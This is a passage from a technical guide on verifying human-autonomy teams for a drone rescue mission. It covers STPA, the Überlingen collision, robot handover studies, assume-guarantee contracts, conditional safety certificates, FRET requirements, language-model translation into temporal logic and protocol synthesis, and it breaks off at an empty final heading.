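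However, the checker can prove little about progress with this model. The modelled coordinator may do anything, including veto every request, so the checker cannot show that the drone ever crosses. It can still show that every request is answered or lapses, but only because the drone's timer does not depend on the coordinator.

Another way is to write down the procedure that the coordinator should follow, along with the errors a person might make. To veto a crossing, the coordinator might:

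1. Select the drone on the screen.
2. Press "veto".
3. Read the drone's confirmation.
4. Start again if the confirmation is missing or names another drone.

Suppose the listed errors are skipping a step, repeating a step, swapping two neighbouring steps and selecting the wrong drone. That gives 4 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 12 single errors and at most 66 pairs, which a program can check quickly. A coordinator who selects the wrong drone discovers the mistake when reading the confirmation at step 3, and skipping step 3 does no harm if the veto reached the right drone. An engineer could therefore prove that no single listed error lets a vetoed crossing go ahead, provided that the link works and there is time for a second attempt. The program would also find pairs of errors that let a vetoed crossing go ahead, such as selecting the wrong drone and then not reading the confirmation.

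This model takes more work to build because someone has to watch coordinators on the job to learn what they do. It also covers only the errors on the list. If coordinators usually give a veto over the voice radio and the model leaves this out, the proof doesn't apply to the procedure they usually follow.

The third way is to estimate probabilities from data. Suppose coordinators sent a veto within ten seconds of a danger appearing in 97 of 100 logged cases, and the link delivers 99% of messages. If the two are independent, and a danger appears just over ten seconds before the last moment the drone can stop, a veto has about a 96% chance of arriving in time. Engineers can use such figures to compare designs, for example to see how much an earlier warning would help, but not to show that the veto always works. With only 100 cases, the coordinators' true rate could be anywhere from about 92%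 to 99%, and it may be lower in worse weather or with less experienced people.

The mission's constraints must hold whatever the coordinator does, so they require the first model. The second is more useful for designing the coordinator's screen, and the third for estimating how often crossings will be late.

### Approval is not the same as a veto

Whether an autonomous system may act when a person doesn't respond depends on how its designers give that person authority. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) distinguishes a "human approver", without whose consent the AI cannot act, from "command by veto", where the AI goes ahead unless the person objects. If the coordinator's message gets lost, the drone stays out if it needs approval but enters if the coordinator only has a veto. The rescue mission uses both, because the drone needs approval before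 it crosses and the coordinator can revoke that approval afterwards.

Singh and Szajnfarber simulated an uncrewed vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the road ahead. Either an AI or a person judged whether each road was clear and chose the route. Changing only how the two shared this work significantly changed the results. The results of mixed teams did not always fall between those of the person alone and the AI alone.

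The people in this study were also simulated, by software that followed simple rules. One of these simulated people became more suspicious each time a road seemed clear. The study therefore gives good reason to test the exact arrangement a mission will use, but it does not show which arrangement works best with real people.

### A robot that hands over a table leg

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compares a probabilistic model of a person with a simulation and with real people. In the task, a robot holds out a table leg and says it is ready. The person says they are ready too, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot should let go only if its sensors detect the person's gaze, the pull and a hand on the leg. Farrell and colleagues included this work among their 11 case studies in 2026.

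The researchers wanted to know how often the handover would succeed. At first, the three methods disagreed.

| Method | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% (80 of 100) | 87.8% (439 of 500) |
| Trials with ten volunteers | 88% (88 of 100) | Not repeated |

The formal model left out the possibility of the robot dropping the leg. It also let the robot keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds, so it nearly always got three correct readings eventually. In the simulation, the robot did drop the leg, but in 20% of attempts, compared with 2% in the trials.

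In the trials, people sometimes pulled more gently than the researchers had expected. The robot failed to detect the pull in 7 of the 98 trials in which it had kept its grip, and it misjudged the position of the hand in another 3. One volunteer accounted for 4 of the 12 failures, while four volunteers had none.

After the researchers corrected the simulation, it revealed a fault that the trials had missed. In one of 500 runs, the robot's motion planner did not respond in time and the control program crashed. If this happens in 0.2% of handovers, 100 trials have an 82% chance of missing it. Webster and colleagues added the crash to the formal model and showed that, within the model, it was the only way for the robot to fail to reach a decision. Neither simulation nor trials could have shown this.

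The final agreement confirms that the researchers now understood why handovers failed, but it is not independent evidence for the figure of 88%, because they had adjusted both models to match the trials. The formal result is the product of four success rates, 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998, and the first three come from the trials. With 100 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%, which is still precise enough to conclude that the robot missed the 95% target for factory use and met the 60% target for research.

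For a system that needs a person's consent, it is more important that the robot does not let go if the person is not ready. None of the three methods really tested this requirement, although their results appeared to support it or at least not to contradict it. The volunteers were ready in every trial. The formal model gave a 100% probability that the requirement would be met, but it assumed that the person always behaved correctly and that the sensors never reported readiness by mistake. In the simulation, the robot passed all 53 relevant tests, but the test program relied on the sensor reports to judge whether the person was ready, and the simulated person was in fact ready every time. The number of tests equals the total of 32 missed pulls and 21 missed hands in the same runs, so these were apparently cases in which the robot held on to the leg although the person was ready.

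### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and both had TCAS, the collision avoidance system that ACAS X is replacing. The timeline comes from the official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

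| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advises "descend" | TCAS advises "climb" as the pilot starts to descend |
| 34 | The pilot starts to descend | |
| 33 | | The copilot points out that TCAS says "climb" |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it |
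| 22 | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 13 | The crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent | |
| 8 | | TCAS advises a faster climb |

The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly. If both crews had followed their advisories, one aircraft would have descended and the other would have climbed. A model of only the two aircraft would have shown a completed agreement on compatible manoeuvres.

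But the Tupolev crew had a second source of instructions. When the copilot pointed out the conflict, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, then pushed forward again after the controller's second call. The controller also said the other aircraft was at two o'clock, to the right, when the Boeing was approaching from the left.

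The BFU found two immediate causes: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against the TCAS advisory. It also blamed the rules about TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the air traffic control company, which for years had tolerated a controller working alone on quiet nights. The Tupolev's pilots had all taken TCAS training, so unfamiliarity with the system does not fully explain the accident.

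Engineers who verify a negotiation should therefore list everyone who can give any party a binding instruction, including people who take no part in the negotiation. In the rescue mission, an air traffic controller might redirect the helicopter after its crew has agreed to stay out of the corridor, or the second operator might take manual control of its drone. The engineers need a rule for which instruction takes priority, and they have to include these people in the model to test whether the rule works.

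Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an analysis written for pilots, says the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that crews should follow TCAS over a controller when the two conflict. Even with this rule, the controller may not know that a conflict exists. The Boeing crew reported its TCAS descent 23 seconds after the advisory, only 13 seconds before the collision. The rescue coordinator would have the same problem if the drone and the helicopter changed their agreement without informing anyone.

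### Looking for unsafe instructions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding this kind of problem before an accident. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give instructions for using it. Instead of starting with parts that might break, analysts look for instructions that would be unsafe even if every part worked. The method has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death or a failed mission, and the hazards that could lead to them.
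2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can give instructions to whom and what information each receives in return.
3. For each instruction, identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why someone might give an unsafe instruction or fail to give a necessary one.

In step 3, the analysts consider four ways an instruction can be unsafe. The table applies them to the coordinator's power to stop a crossing.

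| Way to be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The helicopter returns early and the coordinator does not revoke permission |
| Given in the wrong circumstances | The coordinator orders the drone to stop when it is halfway across |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The order arrives one second before the drone enters |
| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The veto lasts until the drone can no longer land with 20% of its charge |

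Analysts can turn each entry into a requirement. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives templates for this, such as requiring a controller to give a command within a set number of seconds after an event. For the rescue mission, one requirement might be that the coordinator revokes permission within five seconds of learning that the helicopter is returning.

Step 4 depends on what each controller believes. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) describe a human controller's beliefs as their mental picture of the situation. They analysed a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with a human pilot. They applied the same four categories to information as well as instructions, since a late position report can be as dangerous as a late order.

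*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) works through an example in which an uncrewed aircraft aborts its landing when it has too little fuel to abort safely. Its software detects that the aircraft is slipping sideways at altitude, concludes that the crosswind is too strong for landing, and aborts. The remote operator could order it to land anyway, but expects it to land because the reported wind on the ground is acceptable and the operator cannot see the software's crosswind estimate. After the abort, the operator requests another landing and the software aborts again. No component has failed, and both decisions are reasonable given the information each controller has.

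### Extending the analysis to teams

Basic STPA examines one instruction at a time, so it can miss hazards that arise from combinations of instructions when several controllers act together. At Überlingen, "descend" was a safe instruction for either aircraft as long as the other one climbed. If two aircraft can each climb or descend, there are four combinations, and the two in which both do the same thing are unsafe.

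An analysis of a team therefore has to cover combinations of instructions, who has authority over what, whether that authority can change during the mission, and whether two controllers can command the same machine. The Department of Defense recommends Johnson's *Systems-Theoretic Safety Analyses Extended for Coordination* (2017) and Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) for guidance.

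The number of combinations grows quickly. If each of four parties can give, withhold or delay one instruction, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and the order in which the instructions arrive adds more. Analysts can reduce the work by starting from the hazards. For the corridor, they need to examine only the combinations that could put two aircraft inside it or prevent one from leaving.

### An aircraft flown by a neural network

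In July 2023, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron first let neural networks fly an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. The networks had learned to fly in simulation. The aircraft's own computer limited their commands, and either that computer or a remote pilot could switch them off.

A team applied STPA after the programme had completed its mandatory safety reviews and before the flights. According to the Department of Defense, the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of the issues were ambiguous procedures for handing control between people and the software. The Department does not say how many of the 49 changes concerned handoffs.

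Handing over control was also a small negotiation. The neural network's software requested control and the aircraft's computer granted it, but the remote pilot, who might need to intervene, had no direct indication of whether the software was flying. The pilot could see that "autonomy mode" was on, but this did not always mean that the software was in control. Bowers and Thomas recommended a display that shows unambiguously whether it is.

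The team treated the neural network as able to do anything at any time, like the coordinator in the simplest model. They therefore asked whether the safeguards could handle any command, and found that some could not. The aircraft's computer limited each command separately, so it would not stop a dangerous combination of permitted commands or a series of ever larger swings. The altitude and speed limits at which the aircraft would switch off the network were also hard to change, so the team could test that mechanism only by flying to the real limits.

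The 50 issues are good evidence that the earlier reviews missed important problems, but weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because no second team spent the same time looking for problems another way. The sessions took 11 days, and any careful group might have found some of the issues. The Department also warns that the quality of the results depends heavily on the analysts' expertise, and that STPA does not estimate how likely each problem is. The aircraft's design was already fixed by the time of the analysis, so the team had to deal with many problems by adding procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend using the method during design instead.

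### Whether a person has understood the proposal

If the drone asks the helicopter crew to stay out of the corridor from 10:05 until the drone has left, and the crew presses "accept", the protocol records a valid agreement. But the crew may have misread the time or pressed the button to clear the screen. Verification can show that the system waits for an acceptance before it acts, but validation is needed to check whether the acceptance means what the designers think it means.

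*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Its recommendations may be incomprehensible, take too long to understand or keep changing. A busy controller might then start ignoring the AI, or accept its recommendations without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, but did not measure how often people rely on a system too much.

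A test that records only when a pilot reacts to an advisory can overrate the response. At Überlingen, the Boeing pilot began to descend about two seconds after the advisory, well within the five seconds that the designers of ACAS X allow. But the pilot maneuvered gently, and the aircraft took about 14 seconds from the advisory to reach 1,500 feet per minute. Under the ACAS X assumptions, it would have taken about eight.

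A quick acknowledgement can also hide a misunderstanding. The Tupolev crew immediately acknowledged the controller's second instruction, four seconds after the copilot had pointed out that it contradicted TCAS. The controller could not have learned of the contradiction from that reply.

The Department of Defense's guidebook says that measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Its section on human-autonomy teaming (4.2.8) warns that reaction time and accuracy may not capture how people perform in a complex situation, and that questionnaires about users' opinions are not enough. Current test methods often fail to assess people and machines as partners. The guidebook recommends testing whether the interface lets people make informed decisions, and measuring whether they notice what is happening, understand it and can predict what comes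 next. It also recommends allowing for stress, workload and fatigue, but does not set a score that a crew must reach.

Testers can check a crew's understanding by including proposals that the crew should refuse. In a simulator, the drone might ask the helicopter to stay out longer than its fuel allows. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposals have such a flaw, and two crews each accept 90% of the sound ones. The first crew accepts 10% of the flawed proposals and the second accepts 90%.

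| | First crew | Second crew |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 882 of 980 | 882 of 980 |
| Flawed proposals accepted | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Share of accepted proposals with a flaw | 0.2% | 2% |

The second crew's consent provides no protection, because 2% of the proposals were flawed before the crew saw them. Yet the two crews accept nearly the same share of all proposals (88% and 90%) and may answer equally fast.

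The tester can also pause the simulator just after an acceptance, hide the screen and ask the crew what it has agreed to. The crew should know when it must stay out, what will end the agreement and how to withdraw. Repeating the test with 8, 15 and 30 seconds to answer the message would show how much time people need. At about four words per second, a crew needs ten seconds to read a 40-word message, so it cannot finish reading before an eight-second deadline.

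Flawed proposals should be about as rare in the test as in service, because a crew that expects half of all proposals to be wrong will probably check more carefully than one that has not seen a bad proposal for a month. If 20 in 1,000 proposals are flawed, a tester needs 1,500 proposals to include 30 flawed ones, which takes 25 hours of simulator time at one proposal per minute. Even if the crews refuse all 30, the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that they would accept fewer than about 10% of flawed proposals. The result applies only to crews with similar training and workload.

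If crews cannot understand a proposal in time, designers can extend the deadline, shorten the message or treat a late answer as a refusal. When the manoeuvre cannot wait, people have to learn the terms in advance. The Boeing pilot could respond within two seconds because "descend" had a fixed meaning the pilot knew from training. A helicopter crew that has studied a standard crossing agreement before take-off needs to check only the time, the height and whether it can still comply.

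## Checking agreement patterns against mission constraints

The standard crossing agreement that the helicopter crew studies before take-off is an agreement pattern, so engineers can check it before the mission. A first version for the corridor might look like this:

| Field | Corridor grant |
|---|---|
| Roles | The survey drone asks, the helicopter crew grants, and the coordinator supervises |
| Permitted terms | A start time, a slot of 60 to 180 seconds, and an airspeed of 12 to 18 metres per second |
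| Preconditions | The coordinator has approved the crossing, the corridor is empty, and the crew has no other grant open |
| Commitments | The drone enters at the start time and crosses at the agreed airspeed, and the helicopter stays out |
| Ending | The slot expires, although the coordinator can revoke the drone's permission earlier |
| Safe default | The drone waits outside the corridor |

The slot and the airspeed can take any value in their ranges, so this short table covers infinitely many agreements. A solver can check all of them, whereas testers could check only a sample.

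### Asking a solver for a bad agreement

The engineers write their assumptions about the world as a formula E, the agreement pattern as T, and the mission constraint as C. An SMT solver searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that there are none. The engineers use one to look for a case in which E and T hold but C fails. If no such case exists, every agreement that the pattern permits satisfies C, as long as E is true.

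For the corridor, C is the rule that only one aircraft may be inside at a time. E includes a headwind of up to 4 metres per second and no tailwind. It also includes the assumption that every other aircraft stays out unless it has permission. The helicopter may enter as soon as the slot expires, so the drone must have flown the full 2,000 metres by then:

(airspeed − headwind) × slot length ≥ 2,000

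The solver searches for permitted values that break this inequality. It might first return a slot of 60 seconds, which is too short even at 18 metres per second in still air, when the crossing takes 111 seconds. The engineers can then check the longest slot, 180 seconds, and find that it is not always enough either. At an airspeed of 12 metres per second into a headwind of 4 metres per second, the drone moves over the ground at 8 metres per second and needs 250 seconds to cross. When the slot ends and the helicopter is free to enter, the drone has flown 1,440 metres and is still 560 metres from the exit.

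Flight tests could easily miss this. In still air the slowest permitted crossing takes 167 seconds, so a team that tested the longest slot on calm days would see the drone leave in time at every permitted airspeed.

An input mistake can also produce a meaningless "no bad case" result. If someone types the airspeed range backwards, as at least 18 and at most 12, no values satisfy T, so the solver correctly reports that none break the constraint. Engineers should therefore first ask the solver for a case in which E and T both hold, and check that it looks like a normal crossing.

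### Two ways to repair the grant

One repair is to raise the minimum slot to 250 seconds and the maximum above that. The other is to keep the helicopter out until it has confirmation that the drone has left, as in the intersection protocol with release messages. The table assumes that the drone enters on time.

| Crossing | Slot of 250 seconds | Grant held until exit is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s, headwind 4 m/s | The drone leaves just as the slot expires | The helicopter waits 250 seconds |
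| 12 m/s, headwind 6 m/s | The drone is 500 metres from the exit at expiry | The helicopter waits 333 seconds |
| 18 m/s, still air | The helicopter waits 250 seconds | The helicopter waits 111 seconds |
| The drone stops inside | The helicopter may enter | The helicopter keeps waiting |

The longer slot passes the solver's check, but with no margin. A drone that enters ten seconds late in the worst permitted wind is still 80 metres short when the slot ends. The slot also wastes time in good conditions. Engineers could reduce this waste by tying the slot's length to the agreed airspeed. At 18 metres per second, 143 seconds is enough even in the strongest assumed headwind.

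Holding the grant until the drone is out means the safety argument depends on nobody confirming an exit while the drone is still inside, and no longer on the wind. This is the better fix for a corridor, because a wrong wind forecast then causes a delay rather than a loss of separation. The crew still needs an estimate before accepting, so the pattern could keep 250 seconds as the longest expected wait.

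### Agreements that are safe one at a time

A pattern can pass its check and still fail when a party makes several agreements. Suppose the survey drone can agree to fly a detour to keep out of another aircraft's way. A detour uses up to 8 percentage points of charge, and the drone accepts one whenever it would otherwise expect to land with 30% or more. One detour leaves at least 22%, which is above the mission's 20% reserve, so the solver finds no violation.

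But the drone updates its estimate only after flying a detour. If two requests arrive close together, it accepts both based on the same 30% estimate and lands with 14%, even though each agreement satisfies the pattern. The solver missed this problem because the engineers had used it to check only one agreement. It finds the failure immediately when they use it to check two.

The repair is to subtract the costs that the drone has already committed to:

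expected charge on landing − committed costs ≥ 30%

With 30% of its charge uncommitted, the drone accepts the first detour and refuses the second, because only 22% remains. With 46%, it can accept three detours, which reduce the uncommitted charge to 38%, 30% and then 22%. Under the old rule, it could have accepted five at 46% and landed with 6%.

One argument covers any number of agreements, which checking each number in turn could never do. The drone accepts a request only when at least 30% charge is uncommitted, and each acceptance commits at most 8 percentage points, so at least 22% remains. Flying the detour lowers the expected charge by no more than the amount already subtracted for it, so it cannot reduce the uncommitted charge. The drone therefore never commits its reserve, however many requests arrive.

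The software has to read the figure and record the new commitment in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two parallel negotiations could both read 30% before either records its detour, and the drone would end up at 14% again even though the rule is correct.

### Contracts between separately built systems

The corridor check assumes that the other aircraft stay out, so someone must ensure that they do. Engineers can turn such an assumption into another party's duty by writing an assume-guarantee contract for each system. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) defines this contract as a pair (A, G), where A describes how the system's surroundings should behave and G is what the system must ensure whenever they behave that way.

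The contract for the second operator's drone might guarantee that the drone enters only with a grant, on the assumption that the helicopter crew answers requests within eight seconds. The drone's owner can verify that it meets this contract without showing anyone else the code. The mission's engineers then check that each assumption is covered by some party's guarantee or an agreed fact about the weather, and that the guarantees together imply the constraints. After a software update, the owner rechecks the drone against its contract, and the other contracts remain valid if this one has not changed.

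In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) used the proof assistant Coq to confirm the general theorems behind this kind of reasoning, and believed they were the first to do so. Their proof covers only the method, so engineers still have to show that each system meets its own contract.

The method can go wrong when two contracts rely on each other. Suppose the drone guarantees that it will always stay out of the corridor, provided that the helicopter always stays out, and the helicopter guarantees the same about the drone. These contracts don't ensure that both stay out, because if both enter at the same instant, each one's assumption is false and neither has broken its contract.

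Adding an order in time fixes this. Both start outside, and each must stay out at every step as long as the other has stayed out at all earlier steps. At the first step where either entered, both would have stayed out until then, so both would still be required to stay out. Neither can therefore be the first to enter. Continuous motion has no "previous step", and *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that the conclusion does not follow directly in that case without extra conditions.

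The trick also fails for promises that something will eventually happen. If the crew will reply once the drone sends its route, and the drone will send its route once the crew replies, both can wait forever without breaking a promise at any step. Designing good contracts, especially circular ones, is also much harder than using a given set, according to *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020).

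### Certificates with conditions

A fixed contract has to allow for the worst partner and the worst conditions, which can make it very restrictive. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, instead offer several levels of guarantee, and the systems work out during operation which level applies. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a guide from the German research institute that develops the method, explains the parts:

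- A guarantee is a safety property that the system can offer to others.
- A demand is a guarantee that it needs from another system.
- Runtime evidence is a fact that it can check for itself, such as a sensor reading.
- A tree of "and" and "or" conditions connects each guarantee to the demands and evidence behind it.

Experts write and check the tree in advance. According to *Digital Dependability Identities* (2021), safety experts or an authorised body should issue a ConSert only after a strict manual review of the safety argument, as they would for an ordinary certificate.

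*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The two machines may come from different manufacturers. One hazard is that the tractor accelerates when it should not. The baler's maker deals with causes inside the baler in the usual way and turns causes inside the tractor into demands on the tractor. When a farmer connects the machines, the tractor determines what it can guarantee, and the baler uses that to set, for instance, a maximum speed.

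Someone must also be responsible for the combined system, since no single part has information about the whole job. In the example from Schneider and colleagues, the manufacturers agree that the maker of the baling application is responsible for the cooperation while it lasts. The rescue mission needs a similar rule, but the corridor pattern does not include one.

Matching a demand to a guarantee means comparing ranges. A guarantee of at most 2 metres per second meets a demand for a speed of at most 3. For a minimum, such as a sensor's range, the guaranteed value must be at least as high as the demanded one, so the certificate's author has to mark whether each quantity's limit is a maximum or a minimum. If the author marked the speed limit as a minimum, the check would accept a machine guaranteed only to stay below 4 metres per second.

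ConSerts forbid circular assumptions. The software adds systems one at a time, and a system can join only if those already present meet its demands, so two aircraft that each need a guarantee from the other can never both join. The designers must remove the circular dependency, for example by having the helicopter commit unconditionally to staying out. That commitment also makes the corridor grant work over a radio link that loses messages.

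Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations*, applied ConSerts to a team of search drones. Each drone's certificate combines the reliability of its propulsion, communication and energy systems with the accuracy of its navigation. Good navigation means an error below 0.5 metres, while a drone that relies on its neighbours to help find its position gets a weaker guarantee of 0.75 metres. The certificate produces one of five instructions: continue and accept extra tasks, continue, hold position, return to base or land, or make an emergency landing. A mission-level certificate combines the results for all the drones to determine whether the mission can go ahead as planned, capable drones should take over tasks from the others, or the mission cannot be completed in full.

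A pattern for handing over search areas could require the receiving drone to be certified at the "accept extra tasks" level. A drone whose certificate had dropped to "continue" would then have to refuse the extra area.

Nikolaou and colleagues report 91% availability. They also report that the system detected attacks with false GPS signals, and that neighbouring drones could guide an affected drone to a safe landing. Availability normally measures how much of the time a system can work, not how often a certificate let a drone continue when it should have stopped, which matters more for safety. One project designed the whole platform, so its experiments provide little evidence about certificates from makers who have never worked together.

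### From English to logic

All these checks need constraints that a program can use. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write them in a restricted English called FRETISH and translates the result into temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe seven fields of a requirement: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Their extension of the tool raised the number of sentence forms it can translate from 160 to 560.

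The fourth mission constraint requires every request to receive an answer or lapse to a safe default. In FRETISH it could become:

Upon request_sent Drone shall within 8 seconds satisfy (reply_received | waiting_outside)

The original English gave no time limit, so the writer had to choose one. Without one, FRET defaults to "eventually", and a drone that hovers for an hour before giving up meets the requirement.

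Some mistakes are harder to see, such as expressing the need for permission as "Drone shall before corridor_entry satisfy permission_granted". FRET translates a sentence of this form into a formula that forbids entry until permission is first granted and requires nothing afterward, so the drone could make later crossings without permission. The requirement "Upon corridor_entry Drone shall immediately satisfy permission_valid" applies at every entry.

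*Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System* (2024) gives a drone battery rule in English and as a formula, but the two differ slightly. The English version requires that the battery not be below 50% in flight, while the formula requires it to be above 50%. A drone at exactly 50% therefore violates the formula even though it complies with the English version.

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) translates 146 English requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed into FRETISH. Some contained several duties and others were duplicates, which left 117 different FRETISH requirements. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. "In a timely manner" became 30 seconds in one requirement, and detecting collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9.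 Stating the number gives people who accepted "a high level of accuracy" a chance to object if they don't want a robot that can miss one potential collision in ten.

Chakraborty and colleagues then checked whether any robot could meet all the requirements together, a property called realisability. The check exposed a conflict between two rules. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately if there was a risk, and the other required it to use more than one means of communication before confirming an incomplete spoken command. When a risky command is also incomplete, the robot cannot obey both. They proposed a new wording and ran the check again, but did not report the outcome. In four of the six categories of requirements, the check also failed at the first moment of operation, which they attribute to missing assumptions about how the robot starts.

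They checked each category separately, so a clash between a safety rule and a communication rule would not have shown up. In the rescue mission, one rule might require the drone to leave the corridor as soon as the coordinator revokes permission, while another requires it to inform the crew before changing course. Engineers need to check such rules together.

Translating a requirement into a formula can also lose part of its meaning. Two of the dressing requirements became the same formula, although one required the robot to listen for the user's voice while talking and the other required it to stop talking when the user speaks. The shared formula applies only once the robot has detected speech, so a robot that never listens satisfies it.

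### Letting language models write the formulas

Language models can do the translation much faster, and most of the formulas they write are valid logic, but many don't have the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7% of its system's formulas were grammatically correct but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended ones. *LTLGuard* (2026), using a different test and a small model with extra checking software, reports 92.8% grammatically correct and 67.1% equivalent. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than those tested and would probably do better. But a syntax check would have passed most of the wrong formulas in these tests, and it would also pass most of a better model's mistakes.

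Mavridou and colleagues found in one project that translating into FRETISH first gave more accurate results than translating directly into logic. A person can also read and check the FRETISH version.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, tried to catch errors by having separate language-model agents write the plan and its specification. A farmer describes a job for a robot in ordinary English, and the system then works as follows:

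1. One agent writes the mission plan and another writes a logical formula for what the farmer asked. They share only the number of tasks each has found, because the researchers saw that even trivial exchanges made one copy the other.
2. A program generates examples of missions that would satisfy the formula.
3. A model from a different company compares these examples with the farmer's words. If it rejects them, the second agent rewrites the formula.
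4. The model checker SPIN tests the plan against the approved formula. If the plan fails, the first agent rewrites it.

The researchers ran 14 missions five times each. A conflict in the table means that the third model rejected the examples or SPIN rejected the plan.

| Missions | Successful attempts | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit wording ("below 30°C") | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
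| Implicit wording ("low") | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Requests from farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The overall success rate was 90%, and the system resolved 10 of its 16 conflicts without human help. In one case, the request for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other" could mean three things, and the third model's disagreement led to a better formula. Vague wording made the task harder. The farmers' requests were also vague but contained no "if" conditions.

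The agents are only partly separate. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the plan and the formula, so it could misread a request the same way in both, and then only the third model could catch the error. In one of the implicit missions, three attempts failed but the system recorded only two conflicts. The other failure may have happened before the system began counting conflicts, or a wrong plan may have passed every check.

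The formulas also come from a subset of temporal logic that has no "always" operator. This subset suits tasks that a robot finishes, such as visiting four trees. Most mission constraints state what must never happen, and an engineer using this subset would have to rephrase each of those as "not until the mission is over".

One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field that measures about 285 by 275 feet. The agents had the dimensions, but no formula required the robot to stay in the field. The results record five successes in five attempts for what appears to be the same request.

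### Generating a protocol instead of checking one

If engineers can write a complete specification, they could use a program to generate the protocol from it. This is called synthesis, and it is generally much harder than checking. *Efficient Synthesis of Symbolic Distributed Protocols by Sketching* (2024) notes that a program can always check a distributed system with finitely many states, but no program can solve every synthesis problem for such systems.

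*Synthesis of Reactive Protocols for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (Wiltsche, Topcu and Murray, 2013) describes a program that builds message-handling software for a narrow case, in which a car is about to run a red light and has to find out whether another car can stop. The engineer specifies the order of the messages, how reliable the exchange must be, and the highest share of messages that the radio link may lose. The program then builds the software for both cars, including how often to resend messages, or fails if no number of attempts would make the exchange reliable enough.

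In a simplified example, the program must calculate how many attempts to allow for an exchange over a link that loses 20% of messages independently. A request and its reply both get through with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the exchange may fail at most once in 1,000 times, the program needs seven attempts, since 0.36⁷ is about 0.0008. If the link really loses half of all messages, seven attempts fail about 13% of the time. The protocol still meets its specification, which covers only losses of up to 20%. Wiltsche and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee is useless in practice when its assumption fails.

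A synthesised protocol is correct by construction only with respect to the requirements the engineers wrote down. If the only rule is that two aircraft must never share the corridor, a program could produce a protocol in which no aircraft ever enters it. Checking a handwritten pattern against the same incomplete rule at least starts from a design that a person meant to be useful.

Sketching is a compromise in which the engineer writes most of the protocol and a program searches for ways to fill the gaps. For the corridor grant, the gap could be the minimum slot. If the program tries 180 seconds, the solver returns the slow drone in a headwind as a counterexample, which rules out every slot shorter than 250 seconds. If the engineer had allowed only values up to 180 seconds, the program should report that no value works.

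Scythe, the tool in the 2024 paper, completed sketches of protocols including variants of Raft, which keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (2025) introduces PolySemist, to its developers' knowledge the first tool to synthesise a protocol from scratch in TLA+, a specification language also used in industry. For a mission with people in it, checking a pattern still seems a better starting point than synthesis, because the crew has to learn the agreement and engineers can keep it familiar while they repair the one term that fails.

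### What the check cannot catch

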